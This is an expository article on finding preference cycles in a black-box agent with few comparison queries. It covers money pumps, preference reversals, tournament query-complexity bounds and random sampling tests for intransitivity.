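# Finding Preference Cycles in a Black-Box Agent with Few Queries

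## Preference cycles, money pumps and queries

An agent has a preference cycle when its preferences run in a circle, as when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Decision theorists commonly regard such preferences as irrational. The best-known argument for that view is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to its starting point with less money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) traces the first example to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who credited it to Norman Dalkey, and traces the name to a 1965 paper.

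Cycles can arise from preferences that look sensible one at a time. In an example that Gustafsson adapts from earlier authors, a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in both cases prefers less sugar. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefer three. They therefore prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

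Most of the philosophical literature starts from a known cycle, but an exploiter who wants to run the pump must first find one. The agent may have preferences over hundreds of options (an option is anything the agent can choose, such as a good, a gamble or an outcome), and the exploiter can learn these preferences only through queries. A query is one question to the agent, usually "which of these two do you choose?", and a query of that form is called a comparison. Every query uses some resource, even if only time.

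### Three goods and a one-dollar fee

Suppose an agent prefers a mug to a pen, the pen to a notebook, and the notebook to the mug. It owns the mug and $10. The exploiter owns the pen and the notebook and charges a $1 fee for each swap, which the agent pays to trade an option for one it prefers.

| Trade | Agent gives | Agent gets | Agent's cash afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mug and $1 | notebook | $9 |
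| 2 | notebook and $1 | pen | $8 |
| 3 | pen and $1 | mug | $7 |

After one lap, the agent has its mug back, the exploiter has the pen and notebook back, and the agent has paid the exploiter $3. A second lap leaves the agent with $4 and a third with $1. The fourth lap stops after one swap because the agent, now holding the notebook, has no cash left.

An exploiter must know that these three goods form a cycle and also which way it runs, since the agent would refuse an opening offer of the pen for the mug. Three comparisons are enough to establish both the cycle and its direction.

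Gustafsson argues that whoever strictly prefers X to Y must prefer it by some margin, and so must be willing to pay some amount, perhaps a minimal one, to have X instead. In the story that opens his book, a university dean charges a job candidate $20 for each of three contract swaps, or $60 per cycle, but the argument does not guarantee a fee of $20, or even $1. This version of the pump also depends on the agent judging each offer by itself. An agent that looks ahead can stop it, though not every version.

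An observer can sometimes find a money pump in purchase records without making any queries. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives an example with two goods. A consumer buys one unit of the first good and two of the second when their prices are $1 and $2, and later buys two of the first and one of the second when the prices are $2 and $1. Each time, the consumer pays $5 for a bundle when the other bundle would have cost $4. A trader who sells the consumer the chosen bundle and buys the other one on the market makes $1 in each period, and ends with $2 and the same stock of goods as at the start.

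Records of this kind can look inconsistent, though, because a consumer's preferences changed between observations. Lanier and colleagues describe a second consumer who buys one unit of each good at $1 apiece and two of each at $2 apiece. A trader can extract $2 from this consumer as well, by losing $2 in the first period and making $4 in the second. But the goods may be festive ones that people want more of in the holiday season. An agent's preferences can likewise change between two queries.

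### When prices and choices disagree

An agent shows a preference reversal when it chooses one option over another but states a higher price for the option it rejected. Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, report three experiments in which people chose between two bets and later bid for each bet separately. One bet in each pair had the better chance of winning, and the other had the larger prize. People who chose the bet with the better chance often bid more for the one with the larger prize.

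An interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic contains a pump built on one such reversal. Bet A gave a male college student 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and otherwise cost him 150. Bet B gave him 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and otherwise cost him 100. The two are worth nearly the same on average, about 385 and 386 points. The student had chosen B over A three times out of three, yet his latest bids were 550 points for A and 400 for B. Sarah Lichtenstein then took him round:

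1. She sold him bet A for 550 points, the price he had named.
2. She offered him bet B in exchange for bet A, and he accepted, since B was "a sure thing".
3. She bought bet B from him for 401 points, one more than his price.

He now held neither bet and had lost 149 points. In general, if an agent prices A at *a* and B at a lower *b*, but chooses B over A, it can lose up to *a* − *b* per lap, plus any fee it will pay to swap A for B. Two prices and one comparison are enough to set up the pump. Before the first lap was over, the student remarked that he was losing money. By the end he conceded that he might change one of his answers, although he still would have been happier playing B.

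A reversal may not produce a cycle in pairwise choices, even with money as a third option. A sum of 475 points lies between the student's two prices, so if his prices predicted his choices, he would prefer bet A to 475 points, 475 points to bet B, and bet B to bet A. *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) concluded, however, that intransitive preferences do not adequately explain the effect. It attributed the effect mainly to people ranking options differently under different methods of asking, and in particular overpricing bets with a low probability of a high payoff. Given a direct choice between bet A and 475 points, the student might well have taken the points. His comparisons would then contain no cycle, and an exploiter who asked only for comparisons would miss the pump.

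### Why three options are enough

Comparisons alone are naturally drawn as a tournament, a diagram with a dot for every option and one arrow between every two dots, which here points from the preferred option to the other. A tournament with *n* options has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 arrows, so ten options give 45 and a hundred give 4,950. A tournament is transitive if it contains no cycles, or equivalently, if all the options can be put in a single order that agrees with every arrow. The smallest possible cycle is a cyclic triple, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

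It is also the only kind of cycle an exploiter has to look for. In a cycle of four or more options, the agent prefers X₁ to X₂, X₂ to X₃, and so on up to Xₖ, which it prefers to X₁. The exploiter can compare X₁ with X₃.

- If the agent prefers X₃, then X₁, X₂ and X₃ form a cyclic triple.
- If the agent prefers X₁, leave X₂ out. X₁ over X₃, X₃ over X₄, and so on back to X₁ is still a cycle, with one option fewer.

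Repeating the step must end in a cyclic triple, because a tournament has an arrow between every two options, so any cycle longer than three has a shortcut across it. A tournament without cyclic triples therefore has no cycles. The graph theory paper *Partitioning Vertices of a Tournament into Independent Cycles* also uses these shortcuts to pass from cycles to triangles.

The reduction also takes few queries. Removing one option at a time takes at most *k* − 3 comparisons, but the exploiter can instead compare X₁ with an option about halfway round the cycle. Whichever way the agent answers, the answer forms a shorter cycle with one half of the original. Repeating this reduces a cycle of 100 options to a triple in at most seven comparisons, rather than 97.

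The argument can fail if the agent is indifferent between some options. If it is indifferent between X₁ and X₃, that pair can't be used to shorten the cycle, and a cycle of four options need not contain a cycle of three. When a query forces a choice, the agent's answer looks like a strict preference even if it is indifferent, but the agent may then refuse to pay any fee for that swap.

### The black box and four different tasks

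"Black box" means that the exploiter sees the agent's answers but not the mechanism that produces them. Computer scientists study this situation as query complexity. *Randomized and quantum query complexities of finding a king in a tournament* (2023) describes a setting in which an algorithm may ask for the directions of arrows in an unknown tournament. Only the number of arrows it asks about is counted, not the computation between queries. The exploiter can therefore think as long as it likes before choosing the next pair, and can base that choice on the answers so far, which makes the procedure an adaptive strategy.

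The exploiter can query the live agent or a copy of it, such as a second instance of the same software. A live agent can remember the questions, grow suspicious or change its mind, as Lichtenstein's student began to do. A copy that starts afresh for each query avoids this, but its answers are useful only to the extent that the live agent would give the same ones, which the exploiter has to check.

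The number of queries the exploiter needs depends heavily on what it wants to know. Finding one cycle may take only three comparisons, if the first triple is cyclic, or it may take a great many. Once a cycle is found, anyone can verify it from three answers.

No such short proof exists for the absence of cycles. Suppose the answers about ten options all fit one order, but the exploiter has never compared the third option with the seventh. If the agent prefers the seventh, then the third, fifth and seventh form a cyclic triple. Yuster (2023) states in *Finding and counting small tournaments in large tournaments* that an algorithm must read the entire input to determine whether a tournament is transitive. Strictly speaking, the exploiter can sometimes skip a few comparisons between neighbours in the order, because either answer leaves a valid order, but with ten options this saves at most five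 of the 45 comparisons.

Estimating how common cycles are is much easier. The base rate of cycles is the share of all triples that are cyclic for a given agent, and the exploiter can estimate it by testing triples at random. If 10 of 100 random triples are cyclic, the base rate is around 10%, give or take six percentage points. This takes at most 300 comparisons, and the number needed hardly depends on how many options there are. Even if none of the 100 triples is cyclic, the base rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean nearly 5,000 cycles among the 161,700 triples of a hundred options.

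Preference cycles can be common yet worth little to an exploiter. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum examined two years of supermarket purchases by 494 American households. At some point, 396 of them (four in five) bought food in a way that contradicted their other purchases. The amounts a trader could have extracted were small, centred on about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 at the average monthly bill of $213. The researchers could not rule out that errors in the recorded prices explained these amounts.

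Finding the best cycle is hard. Fast methods can check whether a household's purchases contain any violation, but with 26 observations per household, Echenique and colleagues counted about 4 × 10²⁵ potential cycles to evaluate. Lanier and colleagues avoid listing cycles by using a simple linear program to compute the most that a trader could extract in total over all periods without losing money in any round. Both calculations use purchase records, which include prices for every choice. An exploiter who has only comparisons knows which way the agent would trade but not how much it would pay, and needs further queries to determine the fees.

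### Answers that vary

So far we have assumed that the agent always gives the same answer to the same query. Real agents often don't, so we describe a preference as a probability. If the agent chooses A over B in 60% of trials, A is the favoured option, and the choice margin *h* is 0.1, the amount by which the probability of choosing A exceeds one half. The margin ranges from 0, where the agent chooses both options equally often, to 0.5, where it always chooses the favoured one.

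When margins are small, asking about each pair once gives almost no evidence of a cycle. Suppose an agent's favoured options follow the order A, B, C, with a margin of 0.1 on every pair. If its answers are independent of each other, they form a cycle with probability 0.24 (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 for one direction, plus 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 for the other). For an agent with the same margins whose favoured options do form a cycle, the probability is 0.28, so the exploiter can barely tell the two agents apart. With margins of 0.4, the probabilities are 0.09 and 0.73, and one round of questions gives much stronger evidence. The obvious remedy for small margins is to repeat each question, and the number of queries this takes depends on *h*.

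When an agent has choice probabilities instead of fixed preferences, transitivity has to be redefined, and there is more than one way to do so. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if the agent chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then it chooses A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires, under the same conditions, that the probability of choosing A over C be at least as high as the larger of the other two probabilities. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) illustrates the difference with an agent that chooses A over B with probability 0.6 and B over C with probability 0.8. The weak condition then requires it to choose A over C with probability at least 0.5, and the strong condition requires at least 0.8. If the agent chooses A over C with probability 0.7, it satisfies the weak condition but violates the strong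 one. If that probability is 0.4, it violates both, and its more frequent choices form a cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A.

A violation of the weak condition does not show that the agent has cyclic preferences at any one moment. An agent could draw one of three transitive orders at random before each answer: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. It would then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. Someone who sees only the answers cannot distinguish this agent from one with a fixed cycle and a margin of one sixth. A money pump may work on either agent, because as long as the fee is too small to affect the answers, the agent accepts each swap two times in three and the exploiter can repeat any offer it refuses.

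Violations of the strong condition are common and much less useful to an exploiter. They tend to appear when some pairs are easier to compare than others. He and Natenzon describe an experiment by Tversky and Russo that used three rectangles, two of equal area and one slightly larger. Prison inmates saw two at a time and picked the larger. They chose the largest rectangle 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape, and they split evenly between the two equal ones. The strong condition would have required 85% in both cases. Female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls, show the same pattern. In trials by Lea and Ryan, they chose call B over call A 63% of the time, A over C 84%, and B over C only 69%. These preferences still rank the calls in the order B, A, C, so there is no cycle to exploit.

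## The worst case: comparisons needed to be sure of finding a cycle

Suppose that an agent always gives the same answer to the same comparison and never declines to choose. With 100 options, an exploiter can be certain of finding a cycle, if the agent has one, by asking about all 4,950 pairs. In the worst case, the exploiter can skip very few of these and needs at least 4,901 comparisons to be certain, even though a good sorting method can put 100 options in order with fewer than 600.

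### What sorting leaves out

Binary insertion, one of the simplest sorting methods, builds a chain, a list in which the agent prefers each option to the next. To add a new option, the exploiter compares it with the chain's middle option. If the agent prefers the new option, it belongs in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. The exploiter then compares it with the middle option of that half, and continues until only one place is left. Adding the hundredth option takes at most seven comparisons, and building the whole chain takes at most 573. No sorting method can guarantee fewer than 525, because 100 options have 100! possible orders and, in the worst case, each answer rules out at most half of those that remain.

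Sorting needs so few comparisons because it assumes that the answers never form a cycle. *Finding an Unknown Acyclic Orientation of a Given Graph* (Pikhurko, 2009) describes a game in which one player, Algy, picks pairs and the other, Strategist, chooses any answer that does not create a cycle. When every pair is available, this game is sorting. The rule against cycles lets Algy draw many conclusions from one answer. If a new option loses to the middle of a ranked chain, for example, it must also lose to everything above the middle. This inference can fail for an agent with preference cycles, because its answers do not always follow the rule.

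Binary insertion still produces a chain for such an agent. When the exploiter places a new option, it has already compared that option with the ones directly above and below, and both answers are consistent with the placement. *Testing Coherence and Identifying Winners in Dueling Bandits* (Haddenhorst, 2022) proves that every tournament has a chain through all its options. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (Dey, 2018) cites work by Bar-Noy and Naor, who used sorting algorithms to find such chains.

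If the agent has cycles, though, the chain may mean little. Take an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A:

- An exploiter who starts with A and B, then compares C with A, gets the chain C, A, B.
- One who starts with B and C, then compares A with B, gets A, B, C.
- One who starts with C and A, then compares B with C, gets B, C, A.

Each exploiter stops after two comparisons with a complete ranking and no sign of a cycle. More generally, *On testing transitivity in online preference learning* (Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2021) points out that sorting-based algorithms return a full ranking whether or not there are cycles, and that if there are, the ranking depends heavily on the order of the comparisons.

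A more efficient sorting method would not help, because it skips the only comparisons that could expose a cycle. An answer can complete a cycle only if earlier answers already connect the two options. For example, if the agent has chosen X over Y and Y over Z, the exploiter would find a cycle by asking about X and Z if the agent chose Z. An efficient sorting method skips that comparison because, under the promise, the earlier answers already settle it.

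### Hiding a cycle behind one pair

One agent has transitive preferences over 100 options, ranked from v₁ (best) to v₁₀₀ (worst). A second agent has the same preferences except that it prefers v₆₀ to v₁₀. This one flip creates 49 cyclic triples, one for each option ranked between v₁₀ and v₆₀.

Every cycle of the second agent includes the flipped pair, v₁₀ and v₆₀. An exploiter that makes all 4,949 other comparisons but never compares these two gets the same answers from both agents, so it cannot tell which one it faces.

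The argument works for any two options that are not neighbours in the order. Flipping two neighbours only swaps their places, so the preferences stay transitive. Of the 4,950 pairs, 99 are neighbours, so an exploiter facing the first agent must ask about all the other 4,851 before it can rule out a cycle. For *n* options, the number of required comparisons is (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2. This grows with *n*², so ten times as many options require about a hundred times as many comparisons.

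An adaptive strategy does not avoid this, because the other answers don't indicate which pair the agent might have flipped. Computer scientists call this reasoning an adversary argument. They imagine an opponent who has no fixed preferences and chooses each answer to keep the question open. *Lecture Notes on Evasiveness of Graph Properties* illustrates the method with a grid of zeros and ones and the question of whether every row contains a one. The adversary answers "zero" for every cell in a row except the last one asked about, which gets a "one", so the question stays open until every cell has been checked. For preferences, the adversary answers according to the order v₁ to v₁₀₀ and can still flip any distant pair that the exploiter has not asked about.

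Choosing pairs at random saves few comparisons. Suppose the exploiter reports a cycle only after finding one, and wants at least a 90% chance of finding one whichever distant pair the agent has flipped. Until it asks about the flipped pair, its search runs just as it would with the transitive agent. So with the transitive agent, it must have at least a 90% chance of asking about each of the 4,851 distant pairs, which means at least 4,366 comparisons on average. Accepting a 10% risk of failure saves about 10% of the comparisons. Haddenhorst shows that if the exploiter accepts no risk, a randomised search still takes at least 4,900 comparisons on average for every agent without cycles.

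Lower bounds that grow with *n*² are about fifty years old. Haddenhorst credits two papers, Holt and Reingold's *On the time required to detect cycles and connectivity in graphs* (1972) and one by Rivest and Vuillemin (1975), with showing that at least (*n*² − 1)/4 comparisons are necessary. For 100 options that is 2,500, about half the newer figure.

Yuster finds the same growth rate for detecting a directed triangle, which is another name for a cyclic triple. The running time grows with *n*², the same rate as the number of answers the algorithm has to read. Once the answers are in, a simple tally even counts the cyclic triples:

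1. For each option, count its wins, meaning the options it beats. An option with *w* wins is at the top of *w*(*w* − 1)/2 transitive triples.
2. Add these numbers up. Every transitive triple has exactly one option at the top, so the sum is the number of transitive triples.
3. Subtract the sum from the number of all triples.

For the transitive agent, the sum is 161,700, the total number of triples. For the agent with the flip, v₁₀ has 89 wins instead of 90, which removes 89 transitive triples, and v₆₀ has 41 instead of 40, which adds 40. The sum therefore falls by 49, which is the number of cyclic triples. Finding a transitive triple takes at most six comparisons however many options there are, because any four options contain one.

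### The shortest proof that there is no cycle

Yuster's remark that an algorithm must read the entire input is nearly exact, but an algorithm can skip some neighbouring pairs. Suppose an exploiter has guessed the order v₁ to v₁₀₀ and only wants to confirm that there is no cycle. It has to ask about all 4,851 pairs that aren't neighbours in that order. It also can't skip two neighbouring pairs that share an option. If it skipped both v₁ against v₂ and v₂ against v₃, the agent might prefer v₃ to v₂ and v₂ to v₁, which would form a cycle with its preference for v₁ over v₃.

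A hundred options form at most 50 separate pairs, such as v₁ and v₂, v₃ and v₄. Skipping all 50 comparisons cannot hide a cycle, because the agent's answers could at most swap neighbours in the ranking. The shortest proof that there is no cycle therefore takes 4,900 comparisons. Haddenhorst proves the general formula, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 − ⌊*n*/2⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.

In their earlier paper, Haddenhorst and colleagues gave the minimum as *n*(*n* − 1)/2 − ⌊(*n* + 1)/3⌋, or 4,917 for 100 options. That is too high, since the formula gives five for four options, but four comparisons can be enough. If the agent prefers both v₁ and v₂ to both v₃ and v₄, it cannot have a cycle. The formula actually gives the length of the longest proof that contains no superfluous comparison. An exploiter who skips v₂ against v₃, v₅ against v₆, and so on up to v₉₈ against v₉₉ saves only 33 comparisons,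 but cannot drop any others because every remaining pair of neighbours shares an option with a skipped pair.

| Options | Pairs | Binary insertion, at most | Shortest proof of no cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 25 | 40 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 573 | 4,900 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 8,977 | 499,000 |

In a real search, the exploiter does not know the order beforehand, so it cannot tell which pairs will turn out to be neighbours. For any even number of options from four upwards, Haddenhorst proves that a search without random choices needs at least one comparison more than the shortest proof in the worst case. The thesis also describes a search that always saves at least one comparison. With 100 options it works as follows:

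1. Ask about all 4,851 pairs among the first 99 options. This yields either a cycle or an order.
2. Compare the last option with the 2nd, 4th, 6th and so on up to the 98th option in that order, which takes 49 comparisons. If it beats one of these but loses to a lower one, there is a cycle.
3. Otherwise the answers leave room for the last option beside just one odd-numbered option. If it loses to the 40th and beats the 42nd, for instance, it can go on either side of the 41st. Skip that comparison and make the other 49.

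The total is 4,949, so the worst case for 100 options is between 4,901 and 4,949 comparisons, and Yuster's remark is off by at least one comparison and at most 49. With four options, both bounds are five. With three, an exploiter may need all three comparisons. Haddenhorst leaves open whether an exploiter may also need every comparison for larger odd numbers of options.

### Checking for a favourite first

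Some questions about a tournament take far fewer comparisons, such as whether the agent has a favourite, an option it prefers to every other. *Lecture Notes on Evasiveness of Graph Properties* gives the basic method: hold a knockout, then compare the winner with every option it has not met. With a balanced knockout, this takes at most 2*n* − ⌊log₂ *n*⌋ − 2 comparisons, or 192 for 100 options. Dey cites a 1997 proof by Balasubramanian, Raman and Srinivasaragavan that no method can guarantee fewer. Procaccia later rediscovered it.

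This is a useful first check for an exploiter, because an agent with transitive preferences always has a favourite. If the agent has none, the exploiter has already found a cycle. Suppose the knockout winner W loses to X in the second stage. X lost to some option in the knockout, that option lost to another, and so on up to W. These results form a chain from W down to X, and X's win over W completes the cycle. A balanced knockout of 100 options has seven rounds, so the cycle contains at most eight options.

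The check is much weaker against a single hidden flip. The agent that prefers v₆₀ to v₁₀ still has v₁ as its favourite, so it passes. Only 98 of the 4,851 possible flips involve v₁ and so leave the agent without a favourite.

Dey studies the harder problem of finding the top cycle, the smallest group of options whose members the agent prefers to everything outside the group. Dey proves that the number of comparisons needed grows with *n*², again by hiding one pair. Suppose there are two groups of 50 options, and the agent's preferences within each group include a ring through all 50. Whenever the exploiter compares options from different groups, the agent chooses the one from the first group. If the agent would do so for all 2,500 such pairs, the top cycle is the first group. If it would choose the option from the second group in even one pair, that preference joins the two rings, and the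 top cycle contains all 100 options. The exploiter therefore has to ask about all 2,500 pairs.

This result matters less to someone who only wants to run a money pump, because most of the comparisons go into finding where the top cycle ends, which they do not need to know. The agent in Dey's proof has a ring of 50 options at the top, so the check for a favourite would produce a cycle within 192 comparisons.

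Dey also shows that the exploiter needs fewer comparisons if it knows in advance that the top cycle has at most *k* members. The exploiter divides the options into groups of 2*k* and asks about every pair within each group. Some option in each group must lose to at least *k* others. That option can't be in the top cycle, because a member of the top cycle loses only to other members, and there are at most *k* − 1 of those. The exploiter discards it, refills the groups and repeats. For a fixed *k*, the number of comparisons grows roughly with *n* log *n* instead of *n*².

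### From a backward preference to a cyclic triple

After sorting the options into a chain, the exploiter still has to look for a backward preference, in which the agent prefers a later option to an earlier one. Those two options and everything between them form a cycle, which can be long, but the exploiter can shorten it quickly by halving, as described earlier.

The half of the cycle that the exploiter keeps always includes both of the options just compared, so a cycle of *k* options shrinks to at most *k*/2 + 1, rounded up. In the worst case, each comparison halves *k* − 2, rounded up. The exploiter therefore reaches a cyclic triple, where *k* − 2 is 1, after at most log₂(*k* − 2) comparisons, rounded up. For example, a cycle of 100 options shrinks to 51, 27, 15, 9, 6, 4 and finally 3.

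If only one pair is flipped, the exploiter can find a triple even faster. Once it knows that the agent prefers v₆₀ to v₁₀, it can compare v₁₁ with v₆₀. The exploiter already knows from the chain that the agent prefers v₁₀ to v₁₁, so if the agent also prefers v₁₁ to v₆₀, this one comparison completes the triple. With other agents, each comparison may remove only one option from the cycle, which makes this method much slower than halving.

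Finding the backward preference takes far more comparisons. Suppose the exploiter sorts 100 options in 573 comparisons and then asks about the remaining 4,377 pairs in random order. If the sort did not include the flipped pair, the chain is the original order and exactly one of the remaining pairs is backward. The exploiter finds it after 2,189 further comparisons on average, about half of those remaining, and has only a 23% chance of finding it within the first 1,000. If the sort did include the flipped pair, the chain has one or more options out of place, often with several backward preferences, and the search tends to be shorter. The search is shorter still for an agent with many cycles, and a modest number of random checks may be enough.

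## Agents with many inconsistencies: sampling, sorting and checking

Finding a single flipped preference among 100 options can take thousands of comparisons. When many preferences are flipped, finding one is much easier, and the number of comparisons need not grow with the number of options. An agent is ε-far from transitive if at least ε*n*² of its preferences among *n* options must be flipped to remove all cycles. This is a share of about 2ε, since there are about *n*²/2 pairs. With 1,000 options and ε = 0.01, at least 10,000 of the 499,500 preferences must be flipped, or about 2%. The value of ε is always below 0.25, because for any ranking of the options, either it or its reverse agrees with at least half of the preferences.

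An exploiter rarely knows ε. *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (2010) notes that finding the smallest set of answers to flip to remove every cycle is NP-hard, even when all the answers are known. No known method does this quickly for every agent, but cyclic triples are much easier to count.

### Counting and estimating cyclic triples

Kendall and Babington Smith's *On the method of paired comparisons* (1940) proposed measuring inconsistency by the number of cyclic triples. The tally of wins described earlier gives this number, which is largest when all options have nearly the same number of wins. For example, if each of five options wins twice, five of the ten triples are cyclic.

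With 1,000 options, the maximum is 41,666,500 cycles, just over a quarter of all triples. In general, when there are many options, no agent can have a base rate much above a quarter. An agent whose preferences were set by coin flips gets almost as many cycles as the maximum. Its expected base rate is one in four, because three comparisons have eight possible sets of answers and two of those are cycles.

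An agent with a high base rate is far from transitive. Each pair belongs to *n* − 2 triples, so flipping one pair can break at most *n* − 2 cycles. An agent with a base rate of 6% must therefore be at a distance of about 0.01 or more from transitivity.

The exploiter can estimate the base rate by testing separate random triples, as described earlier, or by asking about every pair in a random sample of options and counting the cyclic triples. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) shows how to put a confidence interval around such a count, assuming that the options are drawn at random from a large population and that the hidden traits of any two options determine the probability that the agent prefers one to the other.

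Because the triples in a sample overlap, the error usually shrinks only with the square root of the number of options, even though fifty options contain 19,600 triples. The error shrinks faster if all options are involved in cycles equally often, so the procedure first tests for this. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya simulated 100 tournaments of 1,000 options under each of four models, and their 95% intervals contained the true value in 93 to 98 of the 100 runs. However, each run used all 499,500 comparisons, and the mathematical guarantee holds only as the number of options approaches infinity. For the same number of comparisons, separate triples usually give a better estimate.

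One of the four models helps predict how long a search will take. In this model, the agent follows a hidden order, except that each preference is independently reversed with probability *q*. The base rate of cyclic triples is *q*(1 − *q*), or 21% at the simulations' value of *q* = 0.3. With *q* = 0.02, the agent's distance from transitivity is just under 0.01, but about one triple in 51 is cyclic, so it is easy to find a cycle by testing random triples.

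### How rare cyclic triples can be

Inconsistencies that are bunched together produce fewer cycles than scattered ones. But Lemma 1.3 of *Unavoidable patterns* (Fox and Sudakov, 2008) shows that, for some constant *c* > 0, every agent with *n* options that is far from transitive by ε has at least *c*ε²*n*³ cyclic triples. Since there are about *n*³/6 triples in total, the base rate is at least about 6*c*ε². An exploiter who tests random triples therefore needs at most about 1/(6*c*ε²) of them on average, however many options the agent has.

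The proof starts with an agent that has *t* cyclic triples and makes it transitive with few flips:

1. Choose a pivot. At least about a third of the options win and lose at least *n*/6 comparisons each. One of these options belongs to at most 18*t*/*n* cyclic triples, because otherwise the triples would add up to more than *t*.
2. Put the options that the agent prefers to the pivot above it, and the others below. If the agent prefers a lower option to an upper one, those two form a cyclic triple with the pivot. There are therefore at most 18*t*/*n* such preferences. Flip them.
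3. Repeat this within each part until no part has more than 36√(*t*/*n*) options. Each split leaves at most five-sixths of the options in either part, and all the splits together need at most 18√(*nt*) flips.
4. Put each remaining part in any order or its reverse, whichever needs fewer flips. This adds at most 9√(*nt*).

The total is at most 27√(*nt*). An agent that is ε-far from transitive needs at least ε*n*² flips, so ε*n*² ≤ 27√(*nt*). Squaring both sides and solving for *t* gives *t* ≥ ε²*n*³/729, so *c* can be 1/729.

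This constant is very conservative, and Fox and Sudakov did not seriously try to improve it. For ε = 0.01, it allows a base rate as low as one in 1.2 million. With 1,000 options, it guarantees only 138 cyclic triples, even though the agent needs 10,000 flips.

An older argument, from *Spot-Checkers* (Ergün, Kannan and colleagues, 1999), gives a much better figure for an agent of this size. It starts from an order that contradicts as few of the agent's preferences as possible. Suppose that X stands above Y in this order but the agent prefers Y. The agent must prefer X to at least half of the options in any stretch directly below X, since otherwise moving X below that stretch would improve the order. Likewise, at least half of the options in any stretch directly above Y must beat Y. So some option Z between X and Y loses to X and beats Y, and X, Z and Y form a cyclic triple.

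The preference for Y over X is the only backward one in that triple, so every backward preference has a cyclic triple of its own. The agent therefore has at least ε*n*² cyclic triples. In the example, that is 10,000, or about one triple in 16,600. For ε = 0.01, Fox and Sudakov's bound guarantees more cyclic triples only when there are more than 72,900 options.

Fox and Sudakov also give a construction showing that ε² is the right order of magnitude. The options form *d* equal blocks, and the agent prefers everything in an earlier block to everything in a later one. Each block consists of three equal groups. The agent prefers the first group to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, and it ranks the options within each group. The only cyclic triples are those with one option from each group of the same block.

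This agent is ε-far from transitive, with ε = 1/(9*d*), and has 3ε²*n*³ cyclic triples, a base rate of about 18ε². Halving ε therefore divides the base rate by four. For ε = 0.01, the agent has about eleven blocks of 90 options, and about one triple in 560 is cyclic. Cyclic triples are eleven times rarer here than in the agent with scattered reversals, although both agents need about the same number of flips to become transitive.

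An agent cannot remove so many cycles by correcting a single answer. *The Parameterized Complexity of Packing Arc-Disjoint Cycles in Tournaments* (2018) proves that every tournament either has *k* cyclic triples that share no pairs, or becomes transitive after at most 6(*k* − 1) flips. An agent that needs 10,000 flips must therefore have at least 1,667 such triples. Changing one preference breaks at most one of them, so an agent that notices a money pump and makes one change still has at least 1,666.

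### Sort first, then check

The exploiter can avoid depending on the base rate by sorting the options first. Every order has at least ε*n*² backward preferences, and a poor order has more, so a quick sort is enough.

With 1,000 options and ε = 0.01, the search works as follows:

1. Sort the options into a chain by binary insertion, which takes at most 8,977 comparisons.
2. Ask about random pairs that the sort skipped. Binary insertion never contradicts its own answers, so all of the backward preferences are among these pairs, and at least one pair in 50 is backward. The exploiter finds one after at most 50 checks on average, and within 114 checks at least 90% of the time.
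3. Shorten the resulting cycle to a cyclic triple by halving, in at most ten comparisons.

The total is about 9,000 queries, nearly all of them used for the sort. The exploiter cannot skip the sort and start from an arbitrary list, such as an alphabetical one. That list would also have at least 10,000 backward preferences, but finding one would not prove there is a cycle without the sort's answers to complete it.

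Random triples can be tested without sorting the options first. A triple takes two comparisons if the loser of the first also loses to the remaining option, because the triple then cannot be cyclic. Otherwise it takes three. The average is about 2⅓ for an agent that mostly follows an order. In the block construction, testing 560 triples takes about 1,300 comparisons, far fewer than sorting. But the strongest possible guarantee for every such agent is one cyclic triple in 16,600, which would mean about 39,000 comparisons.

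### Asking about every pair in a small sample

When the exploiter tests separate triples, it uses each answer in only one triple. Asking about all pairs among 30 random options takes 435 comparisons and tests 4,060 triples. In the block construction with ε = 0.01, a sample of 30 contains a cycle about 93% of the time. Testing separate random triples would take roughly 3,500 comparisons to have the same chance of finding a cycle.

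Ergün and colleagues prove that this approach works for every agent that is far from transitive. Their test picks random options, asks about every pair among them and reports any cycle. It never reports one for a transitive agent. For an agent that is far from transitive, it finds a cycle with probability at least 3/4, and the sample size depends on ε but not on *n*. (Their ε is a share of all pairs, so 0.02 in their terms is 0.01 here.)

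Lecture slides from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics outline a proof that uses a group of options in which each beats many of the others. The proof finds this group by repeatedly removing an option that beats fewer than ε*n* of those remaining. The removed options form a new order, built from the bottom up. Each removal adds fewer than ε*n* backward preferences. If every option were removed, the new order would have fewer than ε*n*² backward preferences, which is impossible for this agent. So the removals must stop at a group in which every option beats at least ε*n* others in the group.

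A large enough random sample will probably include some of this group, and each of those options will probably beat another of them. The sample is finite, so a path that keeps moving from one of these options to another that it beats must eventually revisit an option, which completes a cycle.

For ε = 0.01, this reasoning gives a sample of 910 options at least a 90% chance of containing a cycle. Checking every pair in the sample takes about 414,000 comparisons. That is useless for an agent with 1,000 options, but the number is the same for an agent with a million options, where binary insertion could take 19 million comparisons.

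| Search (1,000 options, ε = 0.01) | Comparisons in the block construction | Comparisons that are enough for every such agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random triples | about 1,300 on average | about 39,000 on average |
| Sort everything, then check | about 9,000 | about 9,000 |
| All pairs in a random sample | 435 for a 93% chance | about 414,000 for a 90% chance |

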